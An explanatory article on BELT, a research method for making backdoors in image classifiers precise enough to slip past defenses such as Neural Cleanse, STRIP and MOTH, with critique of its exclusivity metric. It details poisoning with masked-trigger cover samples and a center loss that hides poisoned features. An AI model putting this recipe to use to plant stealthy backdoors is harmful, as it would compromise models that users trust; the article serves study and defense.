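# BELT: a backdoor attack that makes image classifiers ignore near-copies of the trigger

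## Backdoor attacks and the defenses that BELT was built to evade

BELT, short for Backdoor Exclusivity LifTing, is a training method that makes backdoors in image classifiers harder to find and remove. A backdoor is a hidden rule trained into a model, which makes it give an attacker's chosen answer whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, is present. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, offer the method as an addition to older attacks. The authors work at Fudan University in China, and their group's page for *Belt* (2024) places the paper at that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main conferences in computer security. "Exclusivity" is their word for how narrowly a backdoor responds to its one intended trigger, and "lifting" here means raising. They claim that four older attacks, once BELT has raised their exclusivity, get past seven well-known defenses, with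 almost no loss in the attack's success or in the model's ordinary accuracy. (Most of their tests against defenses used only one of the four attacks.)

### How a backdoor works

Suppose a classifier sorts small color photographs into ten classes, including frog, ship and automobile. An attacker wants it to label as "automobile" any picture that contains a certain small patch of pixels. The attacker adds the patch to some of the training images and labels them "automobile", whatever they show, so the model learns to associate the patch with that label. The trained model labels a photograph of a frog correctly, but labels the same photograph "automobile" when the patch is added. The patch is the trigger and "automobile" is the target class. Qiu and colleagues use this target class in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 such photographs.

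The usual check on a new model does not catch a backdoor. In the main scenario of *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a user has someone else train a model and accepts it if its accuracy on held-out images is high enough. None of those images contains the trigger, so the test does not reveal the backdoor. In one demonstration, a classifier for US street signs mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a particular sticker on it.

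Two percentages measure how well a backdoor attack works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants an ASR near 100% and a clean accuracy close to that of an honestly trained model, since a noticeable drop in accuracy would lead the user to reject the model. Getting both is not hard. In *STRIP*, which introduced one of the seven defenses, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 model with an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 87.23%, compared with 88.27% for the same kind of model without a backdoor.

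### The four attacks that BELT strengthens

The four attacks differ mainly in what the trigger looks like. BadNet, from the paper by Gu and colleagues, is the attack in the example. Its trigger is a fixed patch that replaces the pixels underneath it. Blended instead lays a faint picture over the whole image. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Blended, in which each altered image is α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original image, k is the pattern and α sets how strongly the pattern shows. One of the paper's patterns was a Hello Kitty cartoon, and Qiu and colleagues also use a Hello Kitty image.

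ISSBA and IAD make a new trigger for every image. ISSBA, from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), uses a neural network to hide a short string of text in each image as invisible noise that varies with the image. IAD, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020), trains a generator network to produce a more conspicuous pattern for each input. A pattern made for one image is meant to have no effect on another, and it usually has none. Nguyen and Tran's CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 88.16% of images that carried patterns made for other images.

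### What the attacker controls and what the defender sees

Qiu and colleagues test BELT in two settings. In one, which they call data outsourcing, the victim has the computers and skill to train a model but not enough images, and gets them from a contractor or the internet. The attacker can add altered images to the collection but does not control the training. The defender can inspect both the training data and the finished model, but doesn't know which images were altered and may have no set of images known to be clean.

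In model outsourcing, a victim who lacks the expertise or computing power to train a model has a third party train it, or downloads a finished model from a platform such as Hugging Face. The attacker can then change both the training data and the training objective. The defender has the finished model and a small set of clean images, but never sees the tampered data. The suffix + marks attacks with BELT in which the attacker supplies only data, and ++ marks those in which the attacker also runs the training, so BadNet with BELT is called BadNet+ or BadNet++.

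Qiu and colleagues assign two of the seven defenses, STRIP and SentiNet, to the data setting and the other five to the model setting, although a victim in the data setting can also use those five with a small clean dataset. But Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for a user who receives a finished model and screens incoming images, and they assume that this user never sees the poisoned training data. Among the attacks, Blended and ISSBA need only altered data, but Nguyen and Tran designed IAD for an attacker with total control over training, so a data-only IAD+ is an adaptation by Qiu and colleagues.

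### Why an altered trigger still works

Attackers pick triggers that a model can learn easily. A fixed block of pixels, for example, is much easier to recognize than the shape of a car. Qiu and colleagues trace two consequences to this. The ASR is near 100%, and the backdoor tolerates changes to the trigger, because such a strong feature remains recognizable under noise or interference. The ordinary poisoned training set also contributes to this tolerance. It contains images with the complete patch, always labeled "automobile", and images with no patch, which have their correct labels, but no images with three-quarters of a patch. Nothing in the training therefore discourages the model from answering "automobile" when only part of the patch is present. BELT works by adding the missing examples to the training set.

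Attackers have often wanted this tolerance. A sticker on a real road sign, for example, has to work from different angles and in different light. Chen and colleagues relied on it in a face recognition experiment. They trained the model with 57 poisoned photographs in which a pair of sunglasses was blended in at α = 0.2, barely visible. When they attacked the model with the sunglasses at full strength, the ASR was over 90%.

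Qiu and colleagues use the term "fuzzy trigger" for an altered trigger that still activates the backdoor. If t is the original trigger and δ is any nonzero change to it, then t + δ is a fuzzy trigger when the model gives the same answer for an image bearing t + δ as for one bearing t. Because δ can be any size, a pattern that looks nothing like the original also qualifies if it activates the backdoor.

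This helps defenders a good deal, because they are unlikely to guess the trigger pixel for pixel, and a working substitute is usually enough. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues recovered such substitutes from backdoored models. Every substitute had an ASR above 97.5%, slightly better than the original triggers, which were all above 97.0%. Some substitutes lacked several pixels of the original patch, and those from models for color images had many pixels of the wrong color. In one face recognition model, the original patch measured 576 pixels, while the substitute had a total weight of only about 171. In two models backdoored by a different kind of attack, the substitute appeared in another part of the image. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for these differences. The model may not learn the exact shape and color of the trigger, and their search penalizes large patterns, so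 it drops pixels that the backdoor does not need.

Old-style triggers have another weakness besides tolerance. Li and colleagues, like Nguyen and Tran, point out that the same trigger works on every image, so a defender can look for a single pattern that has the same effect everywhere. ISSBA and IAD remove this weakness. BELT applied to BadNet removes only the tolerance, since the patch stays fixed and still works on any image. Whether this is enough to defeat a defense depends on how the defense works.

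### Defenses that search for a substitute trigger

All seven defenses act on a model after its training and date from 2018 to 2022. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that two of the seven, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, were the second and third most popular baselines.

Neural Cleanse takes the suspect model and a set of clean images. For each class in turn it runs a trigger inversion, that is, it searches by optimization for a pattern that would activate a backdoor if there were one. The search minimizes

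ℓ(y, f(A(x, m, Δ))) + λ·|m|

over the pattern Δ and the mask m, which says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Here A(x, m, Δ) is the clean image x with the pattern on it, f is the model, ℓ is a penalty for any answer other than the class y under test, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how much size counts. The result is a small pattern that sends more than 99% of the clean images to class y. For most classes this takes a fairly large pattern, because turning frogs, ships and horses all into birds requires a lot of change. For the target class of a backdoor there is a shortcut, and the pattern comes out unusually small.

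Neural Cleanse divides the distance between a class's pattern size and the median size by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. If this anomaly index is above 2 and the pattern is smaller than the median, Neural Cleanse labels the class as infected. In Wang and colleagues' original experiments, all six infected models scored above 3 and all the clean ones scored below 2.

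ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) looks for backdoors by examining a model's neurons. As Qiu and colleagues describe it, the method runs a few clean images through the model, raises the activation of one neuron at a time while holding the others fixed, and records whether the output for some class jumps. It then reverse-engineers a trigger for each of the ten most suspicious neurons. ABS classifies the model as backdoored if any of these triggers succeeds on more than 88% of images.

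MOTH (Model Orthogonalization) repairs a model but does not detect whether it has a backdoor. For a pair of classes, such as frog and automobile, it uses trigger inversion to find the smallest pattern that makes the model classify frogs as automobiles and the smallest that does the reverse. It adds these patterns to images, keeps the correct labels, and trains the model further on them so that the model learns to ignore the patterns. It focuses on the pairs of classes that this training pushes furthest apart. The repair has worked if the ASR falls and clean accuracy is maintained.

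Neural Cleanse, ABS and MOTH all depend directly on a fuzzy trigger, one whose near-copies also work. They search for the trigger in small steps, each guided by whether the current pattern is getting closer to working, so the search has little guidance if near-copies have no effect. An inversion could in principle land exactly on the original trigger without this tolerance. MOTH also needs what the model unlearns about the substitute trigger it finds to carry over to the real one. If the two have little in common, the retraining removes a harmless shortcut and the backdoor stays.

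### Defenses that reuse parts of a suspicious image

STRIP checks one incoming image at a time while the model is in use. It blends the image with a number of clean ones (100 in the main experiments) and passes all the blends through the model. A photograph of the digit 8, mixed with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, draws a different answer each time. If the 8 carries a trigger, the answer is the target class every time. To measure this, Gao and colleagues compute an entropy

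H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ

where N is the number of blends and yₙᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for blend n. Strictly speaking, the formula averages how uncertain the model is about each blend, not how much the answers differ from one blend to the next, but the paper treats it as a measure of both. To set the threshold, the defender computes H for images known to be clean and chooses the share of them to reject wrongly, for instance 1%. STRIP flags any image whose entropy falls below the corresponding value.

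This defense depends on a fuzzy trigger. Each blend mixes other pixels into the trigger, so the model receives only weakened versions of it. If those versions do not activate the backdoor, the model responds to the blends of a triggered image as it would to those of any other image.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) also examines single images. It uses Grad-CAM, which maps the parts of an image that most influenced the model's answer, to cut out the most influential region. It then pastes that region onto clean images and counts how many then get the same answer as the suspicious image. Because a large region can cause mistakes merely by covering up the object, SentiNet also fills the same region with random noise as a control and records the model's average confidence. A simple classifier fitted to clean examples flags any image whose two numbers fall outside their normal range.

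The less accurately SentiNet cuts out the trigger patch, the more it relies on the backdoor responding to inexact triggers. If the cut region contains the whole patch, the pasted copy is exact, and even a backdoor that tolerates very little variation should respond. But the Grad-CAM map used to choose the region is coarse, usually with a lower resolution than the image, and Chou and colleagues keep only the area above 15% of the map's peak value. When the cut loses part of the patch, SentiNet works only if the backdoor responds to an incomplete trigger.

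### Defenses with a less clear dependence

MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) trains a classifier to detect backdoors in other classifiers. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) train many "shadow models", some clean and some with widely varied backdoors, and run the same small set of queries through each. A meta-classifier learns to tell the two groups apart from their outputs, and training also adjusts the queries to make those outputs as informative as possible. MNTD then runs the queries through a suspect model and scores its outputs, with a high score suggesting a backdoor. With ten queries, the average AUC was 97%. AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give 50%.

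MNTD does not look for the suspect model's own trigger. Qiu and colleagues argue that a narrow backdoor reacts less to the tuned queries, which would make the queries somewhat like weak fuzzy triggers. That is plausible, but the shadow models also contain only ordinary backdoors, so a model trained with BELT may be unlike anything the meta-classifier has learned from. If that is the explanation, a defender could improve detection by adding BELT models to the shadow set.

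Fine-Pruning has the weakest connection of all. It measures how active each neuron is on clean images and removes the least active ones. Further training on clean images then restores lost accuracy. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, combined the two steps because they found that neither was sufficient alone. Like MOTH, the method returns a repaired model without determining whether the original had a backdoor.

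Fine-Pruning assumes that the backdoor sits in neurons that ordinary images leave idle, and it does not use a substitute trigger. Li and colleagues suggest that this assumption probably holds because a fixed trigger is simple enough for a few separate neurons to encode. A backdoor that must tell the true trigger from near-copies might need more neurons, or share some with ordinary recognition, but this is a guess about how the network stores the rule and has little to do with whether a defender can find a fuzzy trigger. Before BELT existed, Wang and colleagues had already found that Fine-Pruning quickly reduced the performance of their traffic sign model. If Fine-Pruning fails on a BELT model, a tester would need to compare the result with the same attack without BELT to tell whether BELT is the cause.

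## How the authors measure the precision of a backdoor

To show that BELT narrows a backdoor, Qiu and colleagues measure the backdoor's exclusivity on a scale from 0 to 100%. A high score means that even a small change to the trigger disables the backdoor. In the abstract, they mistakenly describe exclusivity as the ability of triggers "to remain effective in the presence of input variation", which is robustness, the opposite property. In all the definitions and formulas in the body of the paper, a high score means low tolerance for changes to the trigger.

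### The boundary and the upper bound

Qiu and colleagues call any altered trigger t + δ a perturbed trigger, whether or not it still activates the backdoor. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

The perturbation boundary, δb, is the largest change that the range of pixel values allows. Every pixel moves to the farther end of its range. If values run from 0 to 1, a pixel at 0.3 goes to 1 and a pixel at 0.8 goes to 0. The result looks something like a photographic negative of the patch with the contrast turned up as far as it will go. For a range from tmin to tmax, the formula is

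δb = tmax − round((t − tmin)/(tmax − tmin))·(tmax − tmin) − t

The trigger upper bound, ‖δmax‖, is the size of the largest change to the trigger that still lets it activate the backdoor. Exclusivity compares this upper bound with the size of the boundary. The score is 0% if even the extreme negative of the patch activates the backdoor, because the two sizes are then equal. It is 100% if every change disables the trigger, because the upper bound is then zero.

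These definitions cover less than the word "exclusivity" suggests. They consider only changes to pixel values inside the trigger's own area, so the score does not measure whether the backdoor also responds to a larger patch or to one in a different place, like some of Wang and colleagues' substitutes. The upper bound also depends only on the most distant pattern that works, so a backdoor that responds to nearly every pattern within that bound could get the same score as one that responds to only a few odd patterns.

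Another measure is the probability that an input activates the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program on backdoor detection, includes an analysis along these lines. It uses the probability of the whole set of inputs that activate the backdoor, including those with a similar but not identical trigger. More inputs activate a more tolerant backdoor, so the probability is higher. This measure is arguably closer to what matters to a defender, who can use any pattern that works.

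### Searching for the largest change

A 6×6 patch in three colors has 108 pixel values, far too many for anyone to test every combination. Qiu and colleagues therefore estimate the upper bound by optimization. They began with an objective that is easy to read off from the definition:

minimize −log p(t + δ) − λ‖δ‖

Here p(t + δ) is the probability the model gives to the target class when the image carries the altered trigger. The first term is small when the altered trigger still activates the backdoor, the second favors a larger change, and λ sets the balance between them. The search cannot go beyond the size of the boundary.

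This search often stopped at changes much smaller than the largest one. Qiu and colleagues give two reasons. The second term rewards size without favoring any direction, so the search can follow a poor direction to a local optimum, where no small step helps. The weight λ is also hard to choose. If it is too large, the change grows until the backdoor no longer responds, and if it is too small, the change hardly grows.

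Their final version replaces the reward for size with a penalty for distance from the boundary:

minimize −log p(t + δ) + λ‖δb − δ‖

Each pixel now has a definite direction, toward the farther end of its range. The weight λ starts at a small value such as 0.1 and stays there for the first half of the run. After that, every step adds to λ the model's score for the target class minus its highest score for any other class. While the target class scores highest, λ grows and pushes the change outward. If another class scores higher, λ shrinks and the search puts more emphasis on activating the backdoor. The idea is that at the true upper bound the target class should score only just above the others, since a slightly larger change would disable the trigger.

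Qiu and colleagues tested the two improvements separately on CIFAR-10 models. The numbers are the upper bounds each search found, and a larger number means a more successful search.

| Search | BadNet | BadNet+ | BadNet++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple objective | 5.13 | 6.19 | 6.09 |
| Changing weight only | 5.13 | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| Guiding direction only | 7.76 | 6.39 | 6.21 |
| Both | 7.76 | 6.68 | 6.36 |

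For ordinary BadNet, all of the improvement comes from the guiding direction and none from the changing weight. For the BELT models, using both works slightly better than using either alone.

The method can also make a backdoor look more precise than it is, as the BadNet column suggests. A search that stops early reports too small an upper bound, which counts as high exclusivity. With the simple objective, ordinary BadNet would have looked more exclusive than either BELT version, the reverse of the paper's finding.

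The full search confirms the figure for ordinary BadNet, because 7.76 is the boundary itself (its exclusivity is 0.00%) and no larger change exists. The figures for BadNet+ and BadNet++ have no comparable confirmation. The search moves toward one particular extreme, so it may miss the largest change that still activates the backdoor. For instance, a pixel at 0.45 can rise by 0.55 or fall by 0.45. Those changes are almost equally large, but the penalty favors only the rise. The search could also overestimate the largest working change, because the published procedure returns the size of the last change without checking that it still activates the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their score is an estimate and suggest better numerical methods as future work.

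### One measurement, two scores

Qiu and colleagues posted the paper on December 8, 2023 and revised it on April 25, 2024. Between the two versions they changed the formula for exclusivity. In December it was

Excl = 1 − ‖δmax‖/‖δb‖

and in April it became

Excl = 1 − (‖δmax‖/‖δb‖)^((tmax − tmin)√N)

where N is the number of pixel values in the trigger. In both versions the published score is an average over 100 images, with a separate search for each image.

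The new formula changes the results greatly. In December, BadNet+ on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 94.85%, an ASR of 99.98% and an exclusivity of 16.45%. In April, the accuracy and ASR were identical, but the exclusivity was 84.55%. The new formula accounts for the whole increase, and the backdoor itself seems not to have changed. Under the old formula, a score of 16.45% means that the largest working change was 0.8355 of the maximum. The patch has 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 values with a range of 1, so the exponent in the new formula is √108, or about 10.4, and 0.8355 to that power is about 0.155. Subtracting this from 1 gives 84.55%, which matches the published figure to the second decimal.

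The search found patterns that still activated the BadNet+ backdoor after a change about 84% as large as the pixel range permits, so "84.55% exclusive" does not mean that only the exact trigger works. For Blended+ and IAD+ on the same dataset, the December scores of 1.58% and 2.89% correspond to changes of 98% and 97% of the maximum.

The upper bound for BadNet+ in the table above is 6.68. If the values in a 6×6 color patch are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two unrelated random patches typically differ by √(108/6), or about 4.2. Nearly every possible patch therefore lies within the upper bound, including patches that have nothing in common with the trigger. Presumably most of them don't activate the backdoor. BELT may well have greatly reduced the number of ordinary patches that do, while leaving a few distant ones that still work. But a score based on the most distant working pattern can't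 measure that improvement, whichever formula converts the distance into a percentage.

Qiu and colleagues use the exponent because triggers differ in their number of pixels and range of values. But the ratio already allows for both differences, since ‖δmax‖ and ‖δb‖ refer to the same trigger. The exponent adjusts for them a second time, which favors large, high-contrast triggers. Suppose the largest working change is 98% of the maximum. A 6×6 color patch with the full range of values gets a precision of about 19%, while a pattern that covers a whole 32×32 image gets about 67%.

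The exponent also magnifies the error from any failure of the search. Ordinary BadNet has a true score of zero. If its figure had come from the simple objective, it would have been 5.13 instead of 7.76, and the score would have been 34% under the December formula and almost 99% under the April formula.

Even the ranking of the attacks changes. In December, ISSBA without BELT scored 36.10% on CIFAR-10, far above BadNet+. Qiu and colleagues attributed this to ISSBA's faint noise, which leaves little room for alteration, and to its use of a different trigger for each image. In April, ISSBA's score fell to 21.98%, far below BadNet+. ISSBA's noise covers the whole image, which has 3,072 values, so √N is about 55.4. The two published scores then imply an exponent of about 0.55, and hence a range of pixel values of about 0.01.

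The text of the paper, however, says ISSBA's noise ranges from about −0.05 to 0.05, a width of 0.1, which is ten times as large. With that range the exponent would be 5.5 and the score about 92%, which would put ISSBA back above BadNet+. These figures are only arithmetic on the published tables, and the noise may have been fainter than the text indicates. The demonstration code that Qiu and colleagues released can't show which range was used, because it covers only BadNet on CIFAR-10. Since changing one setting by a factor of ten can reverse the order of the two attacks, comparisons between different kinds of trigger under the April formula mean little. Comparisons between an attack and its own BELT version are safer, because the trigger's size and range stay the same and both formulas put the two in the same order.

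### Whether a trigger can be unique

Qiu and colleagues write that at an exclusivity of 100%, only the original trigger would work. A real classifier is unlikely to reach that score. A neural network's class probabilities change continuously with the pixel values, so if the target class is clearly ahead for the exact trigger, it stays ahead for small enough changes. Digital images store pixel values in steps, usually of 1/255, so in principle a trigger could be the only working one among the patterns that a file can hold. But the highest December score for any attack with BELT was 49.42%, for ISSBA++ on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes.

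In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue more generally against uniqueness. They start from the features that a network computes before its final layer. Their experiments use 512 features, compared with 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Training with a trigger creates what they call a backdoor region, a set of feature values that the final layer assigns to the target class. The trigger moves an image's features into that region. One can estimate the average direction of this move by subtracting the average features of clean images from those of images with the trigger.

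The final layer gives this direction a large weight in the score for the target class, so any change to an image that moves its features in this direction makes the target class more likely. Because the network compresses many pixel values into fewer features, many different pixel changes can move the features in nearly the same direction. Abad and colleagues call such changes, other than the original trigger, alternative triggers. They need not resemble the original.

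Several steps in this argument are expectations or measurements, although the abstract presents it as a proof that such triggers are inevitable. For example, Abad and colleagues think it reasonable to expect most images to move roughly in the average direction. They also assume that the backdoor is robust, meaning that the classifier still outputs the target class after most sufficiently small changes to an image with the trigger. Their reason is that a trigger for real use would have to survive resizing or JPEG compression.

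BELT is meant to reduce that tolerance, so a BELT backdoor may not satisfy the assumption. Adding random noise to the trigger would test this more directly than the exclusivity score, which measures the largest change that still works rather than the effect of a typical small change. But BELT trains the model only against near-copies of the trigger, and alternative triggers can look quite different, so some could plausibly survive.

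Abad and colleagues tested BadNet, Blended, IAD and WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. They did not test or cite BELT. They trained models on three image datasets and searched for alternative triggers by starting from a clean image and adjusting its pixels in small steps. They chose each step to raise the probability of the target class and move the features in the backdoor direction, and they changed no pixel by more than 32/255.

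The CIFAR-10 model with a BadNet backdoor assigned the altered images to the target class 99.78% of the time, compared with 97.30% for images with the original patch. The lowest rate was 63.44%, for IAD on TinyImageNet. Alternative triggers also worked after repairs that disabled the original trigger. After a defense called BAN cut the success rate of the BadNet patch to 11.73%, a new search on the repaired model still succeeded for 80.88% of images.

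But attackers can push almost any image classifier toward a chosen answer by making small, carefully computed changes to an image, whether or not the classifier has a backdoor. These altered images are called adversarial examples. On a CIFAR-10 BadNet model, a standard method for producing them reached the target class for 98.18% of images without using the backdoor direction, changing each pixel by at most 8/255.

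Abad and colleagues recognize that success alone does not prove that an altered image uses the backdoor, so they added the direction to their search. They do not report the same search on clean models, where they only checked that the original triggers have no effect. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how many of the alternative triggers depend on the backdoor and how many exploit weaknesses that any such model would have.

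The alternatives are also not much use to a defender yet, because each one is made for a single image, unlike the patterns that Neural Cleanse looks for, and the search needs the original trigger to estimate the backdoor direction. Abad and colleagues leave it to future work to look for a single alternative that works across many images, and say that finding one would be the strongest evidence for their view.

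The exclusivity scores raise a similar doubt, because Qiu and colleagues also search separately for each image and publish no score for a clean model. A search that can set all 108 values of a patch might get a frog classified as an "automobile" even in a model without a backdoor. Some of the distant patterns that still work on BadNet+ may not depend on the backdoor either, in which case the score understates what BELT achieved. Running the same search on a clean model would show how much of the remaining tolerance comes from the backdoor.

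## How BELT trains a model to ignore altered triggers

### Three kinds of training image

Qiu and colleagues add images with damaged triggers to the ordinary poisoned training set. Suppose the attacker starts with a photograph of a cat. The unaltered photograph is a clean sample with the label "cat". Adding the full patch and changing the label to "automobile" makes it a dirty sample. Adding a partly masked patch and keeping the label "cat" makes it a cover sample.

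The clean samples teach the model its ordinary task, and the dirty samples implant the backdoor, as in BadNet. The cover samples teach it to ignore an incomplete patch. The masked part is random, so different cover samples lack different pieces. A model that responded to the top left corner alone would misclassify the cover samples that still have that corner. To fit all the labels, the model has to respond to nearly the whole patch.

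Training minimizes a sum over the three kinds of image:

L_data = Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + Σ ℓ(y_target, f(x_dirty)) + Σ ℓ(y, f(x_cover))

Here f is the model, y is an image's true label and y_target is "automobile". The penalty ℓ is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. For the cover sample, the penalty is about 0.01 if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if that probability is 0.01. The first term keeps the model accurate on ordinary images, the second trains it to answer "automobile" when the full patch is present, and the third penalizes that answer when the patch is incomplete.

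Cross-entropy is the standard loss for classifiers, so a victim who trains on the poisoned dataset in the usual way minimizes this sum without knowing it. The attacker therefore needs no access to the training process.

### An extra loss when the attacker controls training

An attacker who runs the training can add a second penalty, which Qiu and colleagues call the momentum center loss. It acts on the features that the network computes before its final layers. Each class has a center, a running average of the features of its clean images:

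C_i ← m·C_i + (1 − m)·f_i

Here C_i is the center of class i, f_i is the feature list of a clean image from that class, and m is slightly below 1, so each image moves the center only a little. Dirty and cover samples don't count toward the centers, which keeps the trigger from distorting them. The penalty is the squared distance between each poisoned image's features, A(x), and the center of the class it is labeled with:

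L_center = Σ ‖A(x_dirty) − C_target‖² + Σ ‖A(x_cover) − C_y‖²

The full objective is L_data + λ·L_center, where λ sets the weight of L_center. L_center pulls the features of the cat with the full patch toward the center for automobiles, and those of the cat with the incomplete patch toward the center for cats. The two pictures differ by a few pixels, but L_center pushes their features as far apart as those of a car and a cat. Cross-entropy alone only requires the two to fall on opposite sides of a decision boundary, however close to it.

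The same pull can hide poisoned images among ordinary ones. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) explains that in most backdoored models, images with the trigger form a separate cluster within the target class. One likely reason is that the model learns a trigger signal strong enough to outweigh everything else in the picture. Defenders who have the training data can look for the extra cluster and delete it. If the patched cat's features lie close to the center for real automobiles, there may be no separate cluster to find.

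But the attacker can use this loss only in the model setting, where the defender has no poisoned data to search for clusters. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned images may stand out in the data setting. None of the seven defenses they tested looks for clusters, so those tests don't show how well the concealment works.

The center loss narrows the backdoor a little further. In the December version of the paper, it raised exclusivity for all four attacks on all three datasets, though often by less than two percentage points.

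### The cost in accuracy and attack success

Qiu and colleagues claim that BELT has almost no cost, and for BadNet their main table supports this. IAD gives the weakest result. The CIFAR-10 figures for both are:

| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 94.69% | – |
| BadNet | 93.17% | 100.00% |
| BadNet+ | 94.85% | 99.98% |
| BadNet++ | 94.62% | 100.00% |
| IAD | 93.32% | 99.93% |
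| IAD+ | 92.78% | 97.04% |
| IAD++ | 93.34% | 99.56% |

BadNet+ has slightly higher clean accuracy than the model without a backdoor, while plain BadNet is 1.5 points below it. There is no obvious reason for poisoned data to improve clean accuracy, so differences of this size may well be chance variation between training runs. The 97.04% ASR for IAD+ is the lowest of any BELT attack in the main table, which also covers traffic signs and TinyImageNet. IAD+ also loses the most clean accuracy, dropping from 50.43% to 47.95% on TinyImageNet.

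BELT reduced ASR more in another of the paper's experiments. To test the MNTD detector, Qiu and colleagues trained 256 CIFAR-10 models with ordinary backdoors, 256 with data-only BELT and 256 with the center loss as well. The average ASR was 99.73% for the ordinary backdoors, 85.27% for data-only BELT and 95.44% with the center loss. Because these are averages over many models, the 14-point drop for data-only BELT is unlikely to be due to chance. Clean accuracy was between 61% and 63% in every group, far below that of the models in the main table. A weak classifier may have trouble separating a full patch from a damaged one, so it either responds to both or sometimes misses the real trigger. BELT therefore seems to leave ASR almost unchanged in well-trained models, but not in all models.

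### Which alterations work best

An attacker can also make cover samples by adding random noise to the patch or by replacing it with a new random patch. Qiu and colleagues compared these methods with masking, using BadNet on CIFAR-10. Exclusivity on the April scale was 84.55% with masking, 80.05% with noise and 58.43% with random patches. Without the exponent in the April formula, the largest change to the trigger that still activates the backdoor is about 84% of the maximum with masking, 86% with noise and 92% with random patches. By this measure, masking is only slightly better than noise, and random patches are clearly worse.

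Their explanation is that an attacker can't control how far a random patch differs from the trigger. Masking and noise allow that control, although they found it hard to choose the right strength of noise. Random patches may also look so different from the trigger that a model can reject them without learning much about the trigger's details.

The experiments with different amounts of masking fit this explanation. Exclusivity rose as Qiu and colleagues masked less of the patch, so the most useful cover samples are the ones that most resemble dirty samples. When the whole patch is masked, a cover sample is just a clean image and the method reduces to ordinary BadNet. Some masking is still necessary, because a cover sample showing a cat with the full patch and the label "cat" would contradict the dirty samples.

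### Earlier attacks that kept the correct labels

Some earlier attacks put the full trigger on correctly labeled images. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) calls this trick "Laundry" and traces it to *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), whose backdoor was meant to work only on certain people or objects. In that paper's example, the trigger makes a face recognition system identify a crooked system administrator as the chief executive, but has no effect when anyone else wears it.

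Ordinary poisoning doesn't produce such a backdoor. When Tang and colleagues put the trigger on traffic signs of a single class, the trained model also responded to it on other signs, and misclassified more than half of all triggered images. They then added images, called cover images, of signs from other classes that carried the full trigger and kept their correct labels. The resulting model classified 97% of triggered images from the chosen class as the target class, but only 12.1% of those from other classes. These cover images make the backdoor depend on what else is in the picture, whereas BELT's cover samples make it depend on the exact form of the trigger, which still works on any picture.

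Qi and colleagues used correctly labeled images to break up the cluster that some defenses look for. Their attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, put weakened triggers on training images from all classes, then relabel some as the target class and leave the rest correctly labeled. Adap-Blend blends random pieces of a picture into the training images and uses the whole picture for the attack. SPECTRE, one of these defenses, removed 96.4% of the relabeled images for the ordinary Blended attack but only 6.9% for Adap-Blend.

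The mixed labels reduced Adap-Blend's ASR, which fell steadily from 89.0% with no correctly labeled images in the mix to 56.5% as Qi and colleagues added more of them. (Adap-Patch, which uses several patches, still reached 97.5%.) BELT's labels don't conflict in this way, because images with the full patch are always labeled "automobile" and images with a masked patch always keep their true class. This probably explains why BELT's ASR falls so little in the main table. Adap-Blend also trains the model to give the target class for many partial triggers, which makes the full trigger even stronger, while BELT trains the model to ignore all partial triggers.

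*WaNet* (2021) is a closer forerunner of BELT. Nguyen and Tran, who had also devised IAD, used a slight, fixed warping of the image as the trigger. With ordinary poisoning, their model learned stray pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor by finding a small pattern of scattered dots that had the same effect as the trigger. Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode", in which training images with a randomly disturbed version of the warp kept their correct labels.

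After this change, Neural Cleanse recovered only a large pattern like those it recovers from clean models. The CIFAR-10 model classified 99.55% of images with the proper warp as the target class. It correctly classified 93.55% of images with a disturbed warp, almost the same as its 94.15% on ordinary images. The disturbed images served the same purpose as BELT's cover samples, nearly three years before BELT.

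### Gradient Shaping and why a narrow backdoor is hard to find

*Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) explains more fully why such training defeats trigger inversion. Its method, GRASP, adds noise to the trigger in some training images, leaves the rest of each image unchanged and keeps the correct label. Like BELT, GRASP can strengthen many existing attacks. The two methods appeared in the same year at leading security conferences, GRASP at NDSS and BELT at IEEE S&P.

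Zhu and colleagues measure a backdoor's tolerance by its trigger effective radius. For one image, this is the smallest change to the trigger that makes the model give a different answer, and the overall radius is the average over many images. The exclusivity score instead uses the largest change that leaves the trigger working, so the radius is more informative about a search that is nearing the trigger. Across ten existing attacks on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse was better at detecting backdoors with a larger radius (r² = 0.60).

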